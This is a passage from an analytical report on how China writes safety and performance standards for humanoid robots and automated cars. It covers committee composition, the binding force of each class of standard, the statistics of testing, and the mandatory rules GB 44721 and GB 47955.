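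The institute has promised to coordinate, and one of its engineers, Sun Chuanxing, is both a deputy secretary-general of the new committee and the main liaison to SC42's group on embodied intelligence. But the two committees have a reason to race, because nobody may write a sector standard on a subject that a recommended national standard already covers. SC42 could prevent the humanoid committee from writing a standard on a topic by finishing its own first. An official of the same ministry chairs SC42's parent committee, so the ministry could presumably settle any dispute between the two committees.

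### A ministry with deployment targets

The roster partly supports the view that firms are writing their own rules, since robot and component makers are the largest group on the committee. Yin told Yang that the secretariat wants to build early work on standards into companies' prototyping and model training, which would make it easy for a leading firm's practices to become the standard. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that on 19 August 2026 Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on China's domestic stock market, so it also has outside shareholders to please.

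However, the two robot makers among the deputy chairs say they mostly want help getting robots to work. Peng told Chen (2026), in *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉*, that nearly 80% of the factory tasks that people do well but conventional automation does badly depend on touch, and that the lack of a standard approach to touch sensors is holding robots back. *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) quotes Peng calling standardization "an accelerator for industrial implementation". This fits Roberts and Ziosi's argument that firms readily support standards that help their products work together.

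The ministry, rather than the firms, drew up the list of members, and it also provides the chair. The ministry and the bodies attached to it have 12 seats, or 16 with the four universities it runs. Sector standards are also issued by ministries, not committees. The ministry therefore seems to set the direction, while firms supply much of the detail. If so, the main conflict of interest is inside the state, because the ministry that directs the standards is also responsible for making the industry grow.

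The ministry openly promotes humanoids. In July 2025 an official from its science and technology department touted mass production at a conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China advances toward scaled commercialization of humanoid robots* (2025). In June 2026 the ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies began a campaign to put humanoids and similar robots into routine use in typical settings by the end of the year. The campaign aims for more than 100 valuable applications, according to Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026), and the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

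The campaign reaches individual companies through a planning form, the Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*. Provinces and centrally owned companies fill in how many robots they aim to have deployed by November 2026. The worked example is ten robots that plug high-voltage test connectors into battery packs, a job in which workers risk electric arcs. The robots must succeed at least 99% of the time and take at most 15 seconds. The form has no separate column for safety measures.

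China Southern Power Grid and China Mobile, two of the six likely users on the committee, are owned by the central government. They may therefore have deployment targets to meet, which would give them less reason to insist on strict rules. In the United States, A3 also promotes the industry it writes standards for, but OSHA has no target for how many robots factories should install.

A ministry that promotes an industry can still have good reasons to want strict safety rules. A humanoid that killed a child could set back an industry the ministry has staked a great deal on, and the ministry can make every manufacturer bear the same cost at once. Liang and Jiang call safety standards the most urgent need, partly because public trust would speed up adoption. The committee has also led work on a platform that gives each humanoid an identity and tracks it from development to recycling, according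 to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). By August 2026, more than 28,000 robots had an identity. Combined with the accident database, the platform could show which models hurt people. American regulators have nothing similar for humanoids.

Yin also gave a good argument for making some of the rules mandatory. Companies willingly adopt standards that solve a problem for them, are practical and raise efficiency. A limit on how often a robot may fall on someone could easily fail to raise efficiency, since it may require slower walking or months of extra testing.

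The ministry's two aims conflict when a safety requirement would delay deployment, and so far deployment is due first. The deployment campaign runs to the end of 2026, but in August the mandatory safety standards were still at the research stage. A committee member who wanted the robots to wait for the standards would have to persuade the ministry that set the campaign's deadline.

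## China's recommended and proposed mandatory humanoid standards

In October 2026 China approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots. They are voluntary and take effect on 1 April 2027. On 2 December the industry ministry, MIIT, proposed nine more that would be mandatory for every maker. Those nine are only project proposals so far.

### What each class of standard obliges

The online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) explains that China's Standardization Law, revised in 2017, governs national, sector, local, group and enterprise standards. Five classes matter most for humanoids.

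| Class | Mark | Who issues it | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council or a body it authorizes | Nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails it |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | The national standards administration | Nothing by itself |
| Guiding technical document | GB/Z | The national standards administration | Nothing; it gives guidance while a technology is still changing |
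| Sector standard | A code for the industry | A ministry | Nothing by itself, with rare exceptions |
| Group standard | T/ | An industry association or similar group | Only what members agree among themselves |

The law reserves mandatory national standards for matters such as health, safety, national security and environmental protection. A limit on how hard a robot may hit someone would qualify, but a minimum speed for sorting parcels normally would not.

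A recommended standard can still bind a company that chooses it, because companies have to disclose which standards they follow and their products must then meet them. A robot maker that claims conformity with a GB/T standard to impress customers is therefore obliged to meet it, but a maker that expects to fail can choose not to make the claim. The government can also replace a GB/T standard with a mandatory one later, as it has done for automated driving.

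China is quickly adding non-binding standards. In November 2026 MIIT issued five sector standards that its own humanoid committee manages. They cover the evaluation of intelligence, key components and robot training, according to CNFOL's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that a guiding document that grades the intelligence of embodied AI is close to approval. In June the ministry proposed a sector standard on after-sales service, according to Xinhua. None of these is mainly about physical safety.

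### Who drafted the first six

The first national standards came from the National Technical Committee for Robotics Standardization, not the ministry's 76-member committee. The robotics committee's secretariat is a Beijing company that specializes in automating the machinery industry. China therefore has at least three committees writing standards for humanoids, counting the national subcommittee on AI.

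The drafters are familiar, however. Science and Technology Daily's *首批人形机器人技术国标立项* reported that UBTech, the Beijing humanoid innovation center and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly launched the series. The Beijing center led the part on motion control, and UBTech led the part on task operation, which covers dexterous handling, two-armed work and working while walking. SESEC's roster also lists the heads of the Beijing center and Unitree as deputy chairs of the ministry's committee.

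Gasgoo names Unitree, UBTech, Xiaomi Robotics, Pujiang National Laboratory and Daimon Robotics as drafters of the part on perception. Daimon was the only drafter that specializes in sensors combining vision and touch, and the group wrote its members' technical practices, including such sensors, into the standard. Touch probably helps a robot hold things safely, but a company that sells touch sensors also gains when a national standard treats touch as part of perception.

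The authorities wanted industry to write these standards. E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing center, told Beijing Daily (*从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026) that the authorities had asked leading companies and research institutes for guidance while the industry was still young. The drafters settled on the numbers after repeated discussions with leading makers, start-ups and robot users. E Lei doesn't mention anyone who would work beside the robots.

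UBTech's vice president, Pang Jianxin, argued when the project began that customers had no technical standard for accepting a robot and regulators had none for supervising it. This is a fair point, since common measures help buyers no matter who writes them. In parcel sorting, for example, Beijing Daily reports that companies advertise how many items a robot handles per hour but count them differently.

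The series took only about 18 months to go from approval to announcement. The government approved it for development in April 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025), and the market regulator announced the finished standards on 15 October 2026.

### Performance figures and one safety figure

The six standards cover general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and platforms for testing robots in simulation. Most of the figures that Beijing Daily reports measure how well the robot works. Chinese standards, like ISO's, use "shall" (应) for requirements and "should" (宜) for recommendations, and the newspaper keeps this wording for some of the figures.

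| What the figure measures | Value | Wording | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the robot's own posture and joints | At least 200 per second | Stated as a minimum | Performance |
| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds | Shall | Performance |
| Control cycle of each joint | At most 1 millisecond | Should | Performance |
| Top stable walking speed, unloaded on level ground | At least 1 m/s | Stated as a minimum | Performance |
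| Success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% | Stated as a minimum | Performance |
| Success with objects that deform or break easily | At least 85% | Stated as a minimum | Performance |
| Moving a heavy object to a set place | 15 kg or more | Should | Performance |
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% | Stated as a minimum | Performance |
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s | Suggested | Safety |

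Some of the performance figures also affect safety. A robot that rarely checks its posture is more likely to fall, and one that misreads its surroundings is more likely to walk into someone. But none of these figures limits the harm to a person when the robot fails.

Beijing Daily's wording is easy to misread. It calls the 0.5 m/s limit a safety "red line" in one sentence and a suggested maximum in another. It also describes the 15 kg load first as a recommendation and later as a requirement.

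Leading makers can easily meet several of the requirements. E Lei says that a humanoid updating its posture fewer than 200 times a second can barely move, so almost any humanoid that walks properly already passes. The minimum walking speed is 1 m/s, while the Beijing center's Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 m/s when it ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds at a robot competition in August 2026. The grasping figures are also lower than some factories need. For example, the battery-pack robots in the ministry's deployment form must succeed 99% of the time, which allows a tenth as many failures as the 90% standard.

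E Lei defends the figures as minimum requirements, and even low minimums can force the weakest makers to improve. But the figures can't be used to identify which of today's robots are too dangerous to stand beside, which the standards would need to do to address safety.

### Ninety successes in a hundred grasps

Suppose a laboratory has a robot pick up a rigid object 100 times and it succeeds 90 times. That exactly meets the 90% requirement, but with only 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the robot's true success rate runs from roughly 83% to 94%, so it might fail as often as one time in six.

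A robot whose true success rate is exactly 90% will score 90 or more in about 58% of tests of this size, so two laboratories that each test it once would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time. A robot with a true rate of 85% would still pass about one test in ten. Shorter tests are even less reliable. If the rule were nine successes out of ten attempts, a robot that fails one grasp in five would pass 38% of the time.

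A test method can deal with this by fixing the objects, the number of attempts and the pass mark. To be confident that the true rate is at least 90%, a laboratory would need about 96 successes in 100 attempts. But work on seven national standards for test methods started only in August 2026. Securities Times's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* (2026) reported that more than 200 people from companies and universities attended the launch in Wuhan, with the companies including Unitree, Xiaomi Robotics and the chip maker Horizon Robotics. If the test methods also take 18 months, they will be ready around February 2028, ten months after the requirements they are meant to test take effect.

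The standard for simulation platforms may help in the meantime. Companies can run their robots through the same virtual scenarios under the same rules, and a computer can easily repeat a grasp thousands of times. Repetition narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulation. If the virtual cup is less slippery than a real one, even a million virtual grasps will give a precise but wrong estimate of how often the robot succeeds.

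A precise success rate would still not show whether the robot is safe. All ten failures could be harmless, with the gripper closing on air, or the robot could have dropped a steel part on someone's foot or closed its hand on a finger. Each counts as one failure. Some successful grasps are also dangerous, such as when the robot picks up a kettle correctly but swings it past someone's face.

Failure rates for tasks and for safety functions are also very different. A robot that attempts 100 grasps an hour and succeeds at 90% of them fails ten times an hour. The reliability level common for safety functions on industrial robots allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The robot would meet that level only if fewer than one in ten million of its failed grasps were dangerous. Raising its success rate from 90% to 99% would make it much more useful but would reduce dangerous failures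 only tenfold, assuming the same share of failures was dangerous.

A safety test would record harm separately. The laboratory could put instrumented dummies where people are likely to stand, then count dropped loads, contacts above the force limit, and grasps of anything the robot shouldn't touch. By the rule of three, the robot would need 3,000 harmless grasps in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one grasp in 1,000 hurts anyone.

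### Half a meter per second

The suggested limit of 0.5 m/s near people is the only reported figure that is clearly about safety, and a laboratory can easily measure a robot's speed. Beijing Daily describes the limit as a walking pace, about half the speed of an adult's stroll.

The contact limits for cobots give some idea of how safe that is. If an average humanoid weighing 66 kg walks into someone's chest at 0.5 m/s, ISO's model puts the force at about 395 N when the whole body acts as one rigid mass, and about 336 N when only half the mass counts. The limit for brief contact is 280 N, so the robot would have to slow down to between 0.35 and 0.42 m/s. The model is crude, and soft padding or a flexible body could reduce the force considerably. The limit also marks pain rather than injury, so 0.5 m/s may be reasonable around a healthy adult who can step back, though it is harder to defend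 for a frail person against a wall.

A limit on walking speed also doesn't restrict how fast the robot falls or how fast its arms move, and the arms can move much faster than the rest of the robot. A body in free fall reaches about 4 m/s after dropping 0.8 meters, which is eight times the suggested limit.

Still, the limit could hurt makers, because a robot that slows to half the minimum walking speed whenever a person comes near will work slowly in a busy warehouse. This may be why the drafters only suggested the limit, or they may have lacked the evidence for a firm number. No public equivalent of the German pain study exists for humanoids. If the government later makes the limit mandatory, it will have to define "near" and specify whether the limit applies to hands as well as feet.

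### Nine proposals for mandatory standards

MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invited comments on the nine projects from 3 to 9 December. Anyone who disagrees with a project has to fill in a form and email it to the ministry's science and technology department. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, lists the subjects:

- electrical safety
- mechanical safety
- chargers
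- electromagnetic compatibility, which means that a device neither causes harmful electrical interference nor fails because of it
- cryptography
- sensitive personal data
- data recording
- management of the whole machine
- ethical design

Stan names three robot makers, UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, among the drafters of the ethics standard.

A week is very short for a public consultation, but the only question at this stage is whether each project should go ahead. Consultation on a finished draft normally takes longer. In October, MIIT allowed 60 days for comments on five mandatory car standards, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The next step is for the Standardization Administration of China to assign the projects. When it assigned 77 other mandatory projects, it told ministries and committees to organize the drafting, collect comments and carry out technical reviews (*国家标准委关于下达《家用电动干衣机能效限定值及能效等级》等77项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*,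 2026). People without a seat on a drafting group will therefore probably get another chance to object.

More details are public about the ethics proposal than about the others. According to Xinhua, it would cover robots in close contact with people, including in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. While switched on, a robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact, and a single button would turn off the robot's emotional mode. The standard would also require encryption of biometric data, automatic protection in private settings, deletion of stored data within set times, and permanent erasure of data when an owner scraps the robot.

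Most of these are easy to test. An inspector can press the button and see whether the emotional behavior stops, or read the memory of a scrapped robot. Two others, which would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence, are much vaguer. Lonely people may become attached to any machine that talks to them kindly, and laboratories are unlikely to agree on how much attachment is too much unless the drafters ban specific behaviors, such as a robot pleading with its owner not to switch it off.

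The consent rule will also need exceptions. A care robot shouldn't wait for confirmation before catching an 85-year-old who is about to fall, and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to confirm anything. Carers and doctors know more about such cases than robot makers do, so their absence from the ministry's committee could matter if that committee handles the project.

The makers' interests are clearest in the rules on emotion. UBTech launched lifelike robots in 2026 that can display more than 20 emotional states, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026). The company knows better than most what an emotional mode consists of and how to switch it off, but a strict definition of "excessive" would make its robots less attractive to buyers.

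The science ministry has issued its own ethics guidelines for research and development. Published on 30 November, they call for human oversight and require robots to carry prominent markers and not hide that they are machines, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Guidelines are easier to issue than a mandatory standard because nobody has to work out how to test compliance.

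### Whether the nine cover learned behavior

None of the nine projects is specifically about trained models or balance. The table classifies the projects only by subject, and some could still affect learned behavior, depending on what the drafters include.

| Proposed standard | Possible effect on learned behavior |
|---|---|
| Electrical safety | None |
| Mechanical safety | Large, if it covers falls and collisions while the robot controls its own movement |
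| Chargers | None |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Small; it could prevent interference from corrupting the sensor readings a model uses |
| Cryptography | Small; it could stop an intruder from replacing the model |
| Sensitive personal data | Indirect; it could restrict recordings that makers use for training |
| Data recording | Indirect; it could preserve what the model sensed and commanded before an accident |
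| Whole-machine management | Moderate, if makers have to retest a robot after a software update |
| Ethical design | Direct for conversation and emotional behavior, but not for movement |

Xinhua's summary of the ethics project mentions algorithms, but the requirements it describes concern privacy, consent and emotional attachment, not physical hazards such as a robot tripping over a child.

Mechanical safety is therefore the most important of the nine for anyone standing near a humanoid. The standard could cover learned behavior without mentioning models, as the cobot limits do. For instance, it could require a laboratory to push the robot while it carries a load, and limit how often the robot may fall and how hard it may hit a dummy. If the drafters cover only sharp edges, pinch points and joint strength, the standard will be much easier to write and test but will leave out the main danger.

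Data recording would help after an accident. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the ministry's committee, told Xinhua that without a reliable chain of data it is hard to tell whether the user or the product was at fault. The data could also provide the evidence for a later standard on falls, if someone other than the maker can read it.

The committee's specification for managing robots over their whole life may show where the management project is heading. It gives each humanoid a permanent 29-character code and calls for every humanoid sold or used in China to be registered. A service company that replaces a key part must get permission, link the part to the robot's code and retest the robot. How this affects learned behavior depends largely on whether a retrained model counts as a key part. Makers that update monthly would surely object to a full test each time, but a shorter set of balance and stopping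 tests might be a workable compromise.

The recommended standards currently cover perception, planning and motion control, where learned behavior matters most. The proposed mandatory standards mostly cover hardware, data and how robots behave toward people. This division could change once the drafts appear, especially the one on mechanical safety.

### A hundred standards by 2028

In the founding plan for its humanoid committee, published before the December notice, MIIT said standards were urgently needed for perception and decision-making, operating ability, interfaces for core components, and simulation and testing. It called only for preliminary research on safety and ethics in particular applications. The six October standards came from a different committee but closely match the subjects MIIT listed as urgent.

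China unveiled its first overall plan for humanoid standards on 28 February 2026. The plan doesn't regulate anyone, although *China Sets National Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, on the trade site humanoid.guide, described it as a formal regulatory framework. MIIT followed it in August with a draft guide that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The guide covers six areas, according to Xinhua: common foundations; brain-like systems and computing; limbs and components; whole machines and systems; applications; and safety and ethics. It also calls for more than 200 companies to promote and carry out the standards. The ministry could meet both targets without knowing whether robots had become safer.

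The ministry's campaign for deployment capacity at the 10,000-unit scale runs to the end of 2026, three months before even the recommended standards take effect. The mandatory standards will take much longer. According to AiSeek, each project has an 18-month development cycle, so if the standards administration assigns them in early 2027, the texts should be ready in the second half of 2028. Mandatory standards usually give companies some time to adapt, and two vehicle-data standards that China issued in September 2026 allow a year. With the same one-year allowance, the humanoid standards would take effect in the second half of 2029, unless the government speeds up the process.

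AiSeek also reports that China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If output stayed at that level, makers would produce about 250,000 more between the start of 2027 and the middle of 2029. Some will be small research or entertainment models that pose little danger, and Chinese law already gives makers a reason for caution by holding them liable for defective products. But a new mandatory standard normally applies to new products, so many of those robots could stay in use without having to meet it.

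There is a reasonable case for writing the performance standards first. Regulators need shared terms and reliable measurements before they can set legal limits, and a premature rule could ban good designs or give the public false confidence. This argument is strong for balance, which has no accepted test, but much weaker for electrical safety, chargers and interference, which laboratories have tested in other products for decades. MIIT could have proposed the mandatory standards for these areas much earlier, before it set a deployment target.

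## Automated driving: a recommended standard made mandatory

China has already done with cars what it proposes to do with humanoids. On 30 July 2026 it issued GB 44721-2026, a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, to replace a recommended standard from 2024. The new standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, and from then on the authorities will not approve new models that fail it.

The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, such as on a motorway, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. At Level 4, the car must handle problems itself. China conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026).

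A separate mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, covers Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver stays responsible throughout. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will affect far more people. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) puts the share of new passenger cars with such a system at 70%.

### What changed besides the status

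The 2024 standard was already strictly worded, with "shall" in all the general requirements reproduced in Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). An automated car had to obey traffic rules, pose no unreasonable risk and cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision". But the requirements didn't specify what makes a collision preventable, and carmakers could ignore the standard because it was only recommended.

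LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists 18 changes in the version that the industry ministry, MIIT, put forward for approval in June 2026. The table shows the main differences between the two editions.

| | GB/T 44721-2024 | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of approval for sale |
| Scope | Level 3 and above | Levels 3 and 4, without automated parking |
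| Main safety goal | No unreasonable risk and no foreseeable, preventable collision | At least as safe as a competent, attentive driver |
| Duties of the company | General requirements address the system | Also safety management from design to use on the road |
| Levels 3 and 4 | Same general requirements | Additional requirements for each |
| Checking | Informative annex matching requirements to types of test | Company review, safety-case audit and third-party tests |

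Most of the additions concern checking whether a car meets the standard. An official who can keep a car off the market needs a procedure for deciding whether it passes, while a voluntary standard can leave that to the carmaker.

Some of the additions are also substantive. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the person in the driver's seat can take over, and must stop safely if that person doesn't respond. A Level 4 car must manage risks without relying on remote staff to drive it, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). This prevents a company from selling a car as driverless when its safety depends on a remote operator taking control in time.

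The leading firms may have little to change. Internet Info Agency's *China to Roll Out Mandatory National Standards for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported that BYD and Huawei had installed the necessary hardware before the standard was final. In another report, Internet Info Agency (2026) expected compliance costs to hurt smaller makers most and perhaps drive some out of the market. The standard therefore seems to put fairly strong pressure on the weakest firms, and the largest have a commercial reason to welcome it.

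### Three layers of checking

The inspection starts with a review of how the company manages risk during design, production and use on the road, because a laboratory tests only a few cars for a few weeks. A carmaker that has no system for investigating crashes could fail this review even if its test cars drove perfectly.

Reviewers then audit the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The standard calls for it to be set out as claims, arguments and evidence. LexisNexis lists the provisions on safety cases as revised and the tests of them as new, so the 2024 edition probably already covered safety cases in some form.

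Suppose a carmaker claims that its car can avoid a stationary obstacle in the rain at 120 km/h. It argues that the system reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², so the car needs about 128 meters to stop, and it offers test records showing that the sensors detect obstacles at 150 meters. An auditor might find that all the tests were in light rain, and that in heavy rain the sensors detect obstacles at only 100 meters. The claim then fails, and the company has to improve the sensors or limit the car to about 105 km/h in heavy rain.

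In the final layer, a third party tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* calls these tests confirmatory. They check whether the car behaves as the safety case predicts, since nobody could test every situation. The methods come from three recommended standards, one for each kind of test. These standards will matter much more now that a mandatory standard relies on them.

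Safety cases suit learned behavior better than most methods do, because an inspector can ask the company why it believes the model is safe and look for gaps in the answer. But the company chooses the claims and supplies most of the evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had accepted its safety case as finished, but an official inquiry found in 2009 that about 40% of the hazards in it were still open and about 30% unclassified. The people responsible had treated the safety case largely as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with a long record was safe. The quality of the Chinese audits will depend on whether the auditors have enough knowledge and time to disagree with a carmaker's engineers.

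### What would a competent driver have done?

GB 44721 requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. This requirement is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test.

One way would be to compare crash rates. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. Competent, attentive drivers are presumably safer than average, so matching them would take even more miles. No carmaker can drive that far before approval, and in principle it would have to start again each time it retrained the model.

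A more practical way is to define a model driver and calculate what it would do. An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, does this for a few motorway situations. If another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². An automated car must avoid any collision the model driver would avoid.

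Suppose an automated car is traveling at 100 km/h when another car cuts in at 60 km/h. The gap initially shrinks by 11.1 meters per second. With the model driver at the wheel, it would shrink by about 24 meters in total: 12.8 meters before the driver brakes, 6.2 meters while the braking builds up, and 5.1 meters under full braking until the speeds match. If the other car cuts in 30 meters ahead, the automated car must therefore avoid a crash. If it cuts in 15 meters ahead, the model driver would have crashed too, so a collision doesn't count as a failure.

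The result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. If the model driver took 1.5 seconds to start braking instead of 1.15, the limit would rise from 24 meters to 28, and the automated car would no longer be required to avoid collisions between those distances. Whoever chooses the reaction time therefore decides much of what the benchmark requires. Few people outside the industry would think to comment on that choice, because it looks like an engineering detail.

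SESEC says GB 44721 sets requirements for particular scenarios, but doesn't mention a model driver or a crash rate. A car can presumably fail if it has a collision in one of those scenarios. For everything else, such as a cyclist who hesitates at a junction, the company probably has to argue in its safety case that the car drives well enough, and the auditor has to judge whether it does. Two auditors could easily disagree, so this part of the standard is less testable than the track tests.

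Another difficulty is that machines and people make different mistakes. An automated car never gets drunk, but it may drive into an overturned truck that any sober person would have seen. It could be safer than a competent driver on average and still kill people that driver would not have killed. The national industry plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a higher goal of making automated cars substantially safer than human drivers, but cars don't have to meet that goal to be approved.

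### The crashes behind the driver-assistance standard

In its notes on the September 2025 draft of GB 47955, MIIT gives crashes as a reason for the standard. It blames the crashes on inadequate systems and driver misuse, but doesn't name any particular crash.

The best-known crash happened on 29 March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and three university students died. According to Xiaomi, the car was driving at 116 km/h with navigation-based assistance switched on. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down, and the driver took over about a second later. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h.

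This crash can't have started the project, because MIIT began work in January 2024, but it may well have influenced the text. Representatives of the companies involved wrote the first complete draft at a meeting in Tianjin from 21 to 29 April 2025, less than a month after the crash. The draft includes a test with temporary roadworks and a diversion at night, which closely resembles what happened in Anhui.

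Much of the draft concerns the driver's attention. If the driver looks away from the road, the system has to give a warning within 5 seconds, a stronger one within another 3, and an order to take control within another 5. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must start bringing the car to a stop within 10 more seconds. The whole sequence can take 23 seconds, and a car at 120 km/h travels 767 meters in that time. Even so, two UN regulations on driver assistance are laxer in several respects.

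| | UN Regulation No. 79 | UN Regulation No. 171 | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hands-off warning | Within 15 s | Within 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | Same as No. 171 |
| Hands-free driving on motorways | Not allowed | Allowed up to 130 km/h | Not allowed |
| Warning for looking away | None | Within 5 s | Within 5 s |
| Lockout after repeated inattention | None | 30 minutes | At least 30 minutes |
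| Check that the driver is trained | None | Only a confirmation, for lane changes that the system starts | At every start |
| Data recorder | None | None | Required |

These rules might not have saved the three students, since the driver responded quickly once the system gave a warning. The roadworks tests are more relevant. In the main one, the car must avoid a collision at the highest speed the driver can set, including at night if the system works at night.

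### When "shall" means "shall aim to"

The draft softens some requirements with an unusual phrase. MIIT explains that requirements worded "the system shall" or "the design of the system shall" are absolute, while "the aim of the system shall be" means that the car should comply in principle but may sometimes be unable to because of outside circumstances. If such circumstances cause a car to break one of these softer requirements during the road test, the laboratory consults the maker's own documents to decide whether it passes.

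Some of the most important clauses use this softer wording, including those on obeying traffic rules and keeping a safe distance. The wording may have come from UN Regulation No. 171 rather than from the carmakers. That regulation also says that systems "shall aim to" do certain things, and the drafting group spent its first few months going through it clause by clause. The softer wording is also reasonable, because no car can always keep a safe distance when others cut in front of it.

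The track tests are firmer. There are 46, and 16 of them are also run in the dark for systems that work at night. The tests include a child crossing a junction, a motor scooter that cuts in and an overturned vehicle. But the laboratory runs each test only once. A system with a 10% chance of failing each test would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 46, so the tests are good at catching a generally poor system. They are much worse at catching a single weakness. A system whose only flaw is missing an overturned truck at night half the time would have an even chance of passing.

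The road test lasts 72 hours on motorways and expressways, and another 72 hours on other roads if the system works there. Seventy-two hours without a dangerous error shows only that such errors probably happen less than once per 24 hours of driving. Makers also know the scenarios in advance and can train their models on them, so a pass may be little evidence of how a system handles an obstacle that isn't on the list.

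### Who wrote the mandatory texts

Under SAMR's rules for mandatory standards, ministries are responsible for organizing the drafting but can have companies do most of it. The foreword of the draft that MIIT published in September 2025 names only the ministry, so anyone who read it without the drafting notes might assume that officials wrote the text.

Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) names 19 companies among the drafters of GB 47955, the driver-assistance standard. They include BYD, Nio, Geely, Xiaomi and Yinwang, an affiliate of Huawei. Six are foreign-owned: Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, Toyota and the parts maker Bosch. Testing and certification bodies also took part. For GB 44721, SESEC names the responsible subcommittee of the national automotive standards committee but no companies.

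Other mandatory car standards had different authors. In its *GB《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, the automotive committee (汽标委) names the organizations that led the work on data recorders, and MIIT names those that led the work on cybersecurity.

| Mandatory standard | Subject | Named drafters or leaders |
|---|---|---|
| GB 47955-2026 | Driver assistance | 19 companies, with testing and certification bodies |
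| GB 44497-2024 | Data recorders | China Automotive Technology and Research Center (CATARC), a police research center, the market regulator's center for defective products, Geely and Baidu |
| GB 44495-2024 | Cybersecurity | CATARC, another vehicle research company and a university |

All three standards bind carmakers equally, so a standard's binding force doesn't show who wrote it. Authorship is also a poor guide to how strict a standard is. The companies that drafted GB 47955 accepted a ban on hands-free driving that the governments behind UN Regulation No. 171 did not impose. The companies may have accepted it because the ministry insisted, because the public was angry about the crashes, or because a common rule means they don't have to compete on how little attention their cars require from drivers.

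The police and the market regulator had good reason to help lead the work on data recorders, because they need the data to investigate crashes and defects. A carmaker might prefer a recorder that stores less. No comparable body is named alongside the companies for GB 47955, although the ministry supervised the work.

The companies also had influence that isn't visible in the published texts. MIIT sent the draft to the 137 members of a working group on driver assistance, and 64 of them returned 1,764 comments. MIIT's notes record no major disagreements. Six companies then supplied cars for trial runs of the tests, and the drafters adjusted some tests based on the results. MIIT says this made the tests more scientific and representative, but it doesn't say whether the drafters made any test easier after a car failed it.

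CATARC has a different interest. One of its test centers, in Tianjin, was among the four laboratories in the trials, and CATARC will probably earn money from the tests that carmakers now have to pass. It therefore has a reason to favor thorough testing, and perhaps expensive testing too.

### Who can keep a car off the road

MIIT can refuse to list a model in the official catalogue of approved vehicles, and makers may not produce or sell unlisted models. This is a much stronger power than OSHA has over robots in American factories, because it applies before anyone gets hurt.

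Models that already have approval don't have to meet GB 44721 until 1 August 2028. For GB 47955, MIIT proposed giving approved models until 2028, and until 2029 for the data recorder. It estimated that software changes take three months to a year and new hardware about two years.

A proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would add a second check. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, an automated car would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before its maker could get approval. If the car broke a rule while driving itself, the maker would answer for the violation unless it could prove that the automated system wasn't responsible. The police ministry would lead work on the detailed test rules. Its involvement could be a useful counterweight to MIIT, which is also responsible for growing the car industry. The legislature published the draft for comment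 in August 2026 and had not passed it by late November.

In September the Supreme People's Court also told judges they may order carmakers to hand over complete driving data when they need it to establish the cause of a crash. Without such an order, an injured person would have little hope of proving what the software did.

### Guidance on learned driving

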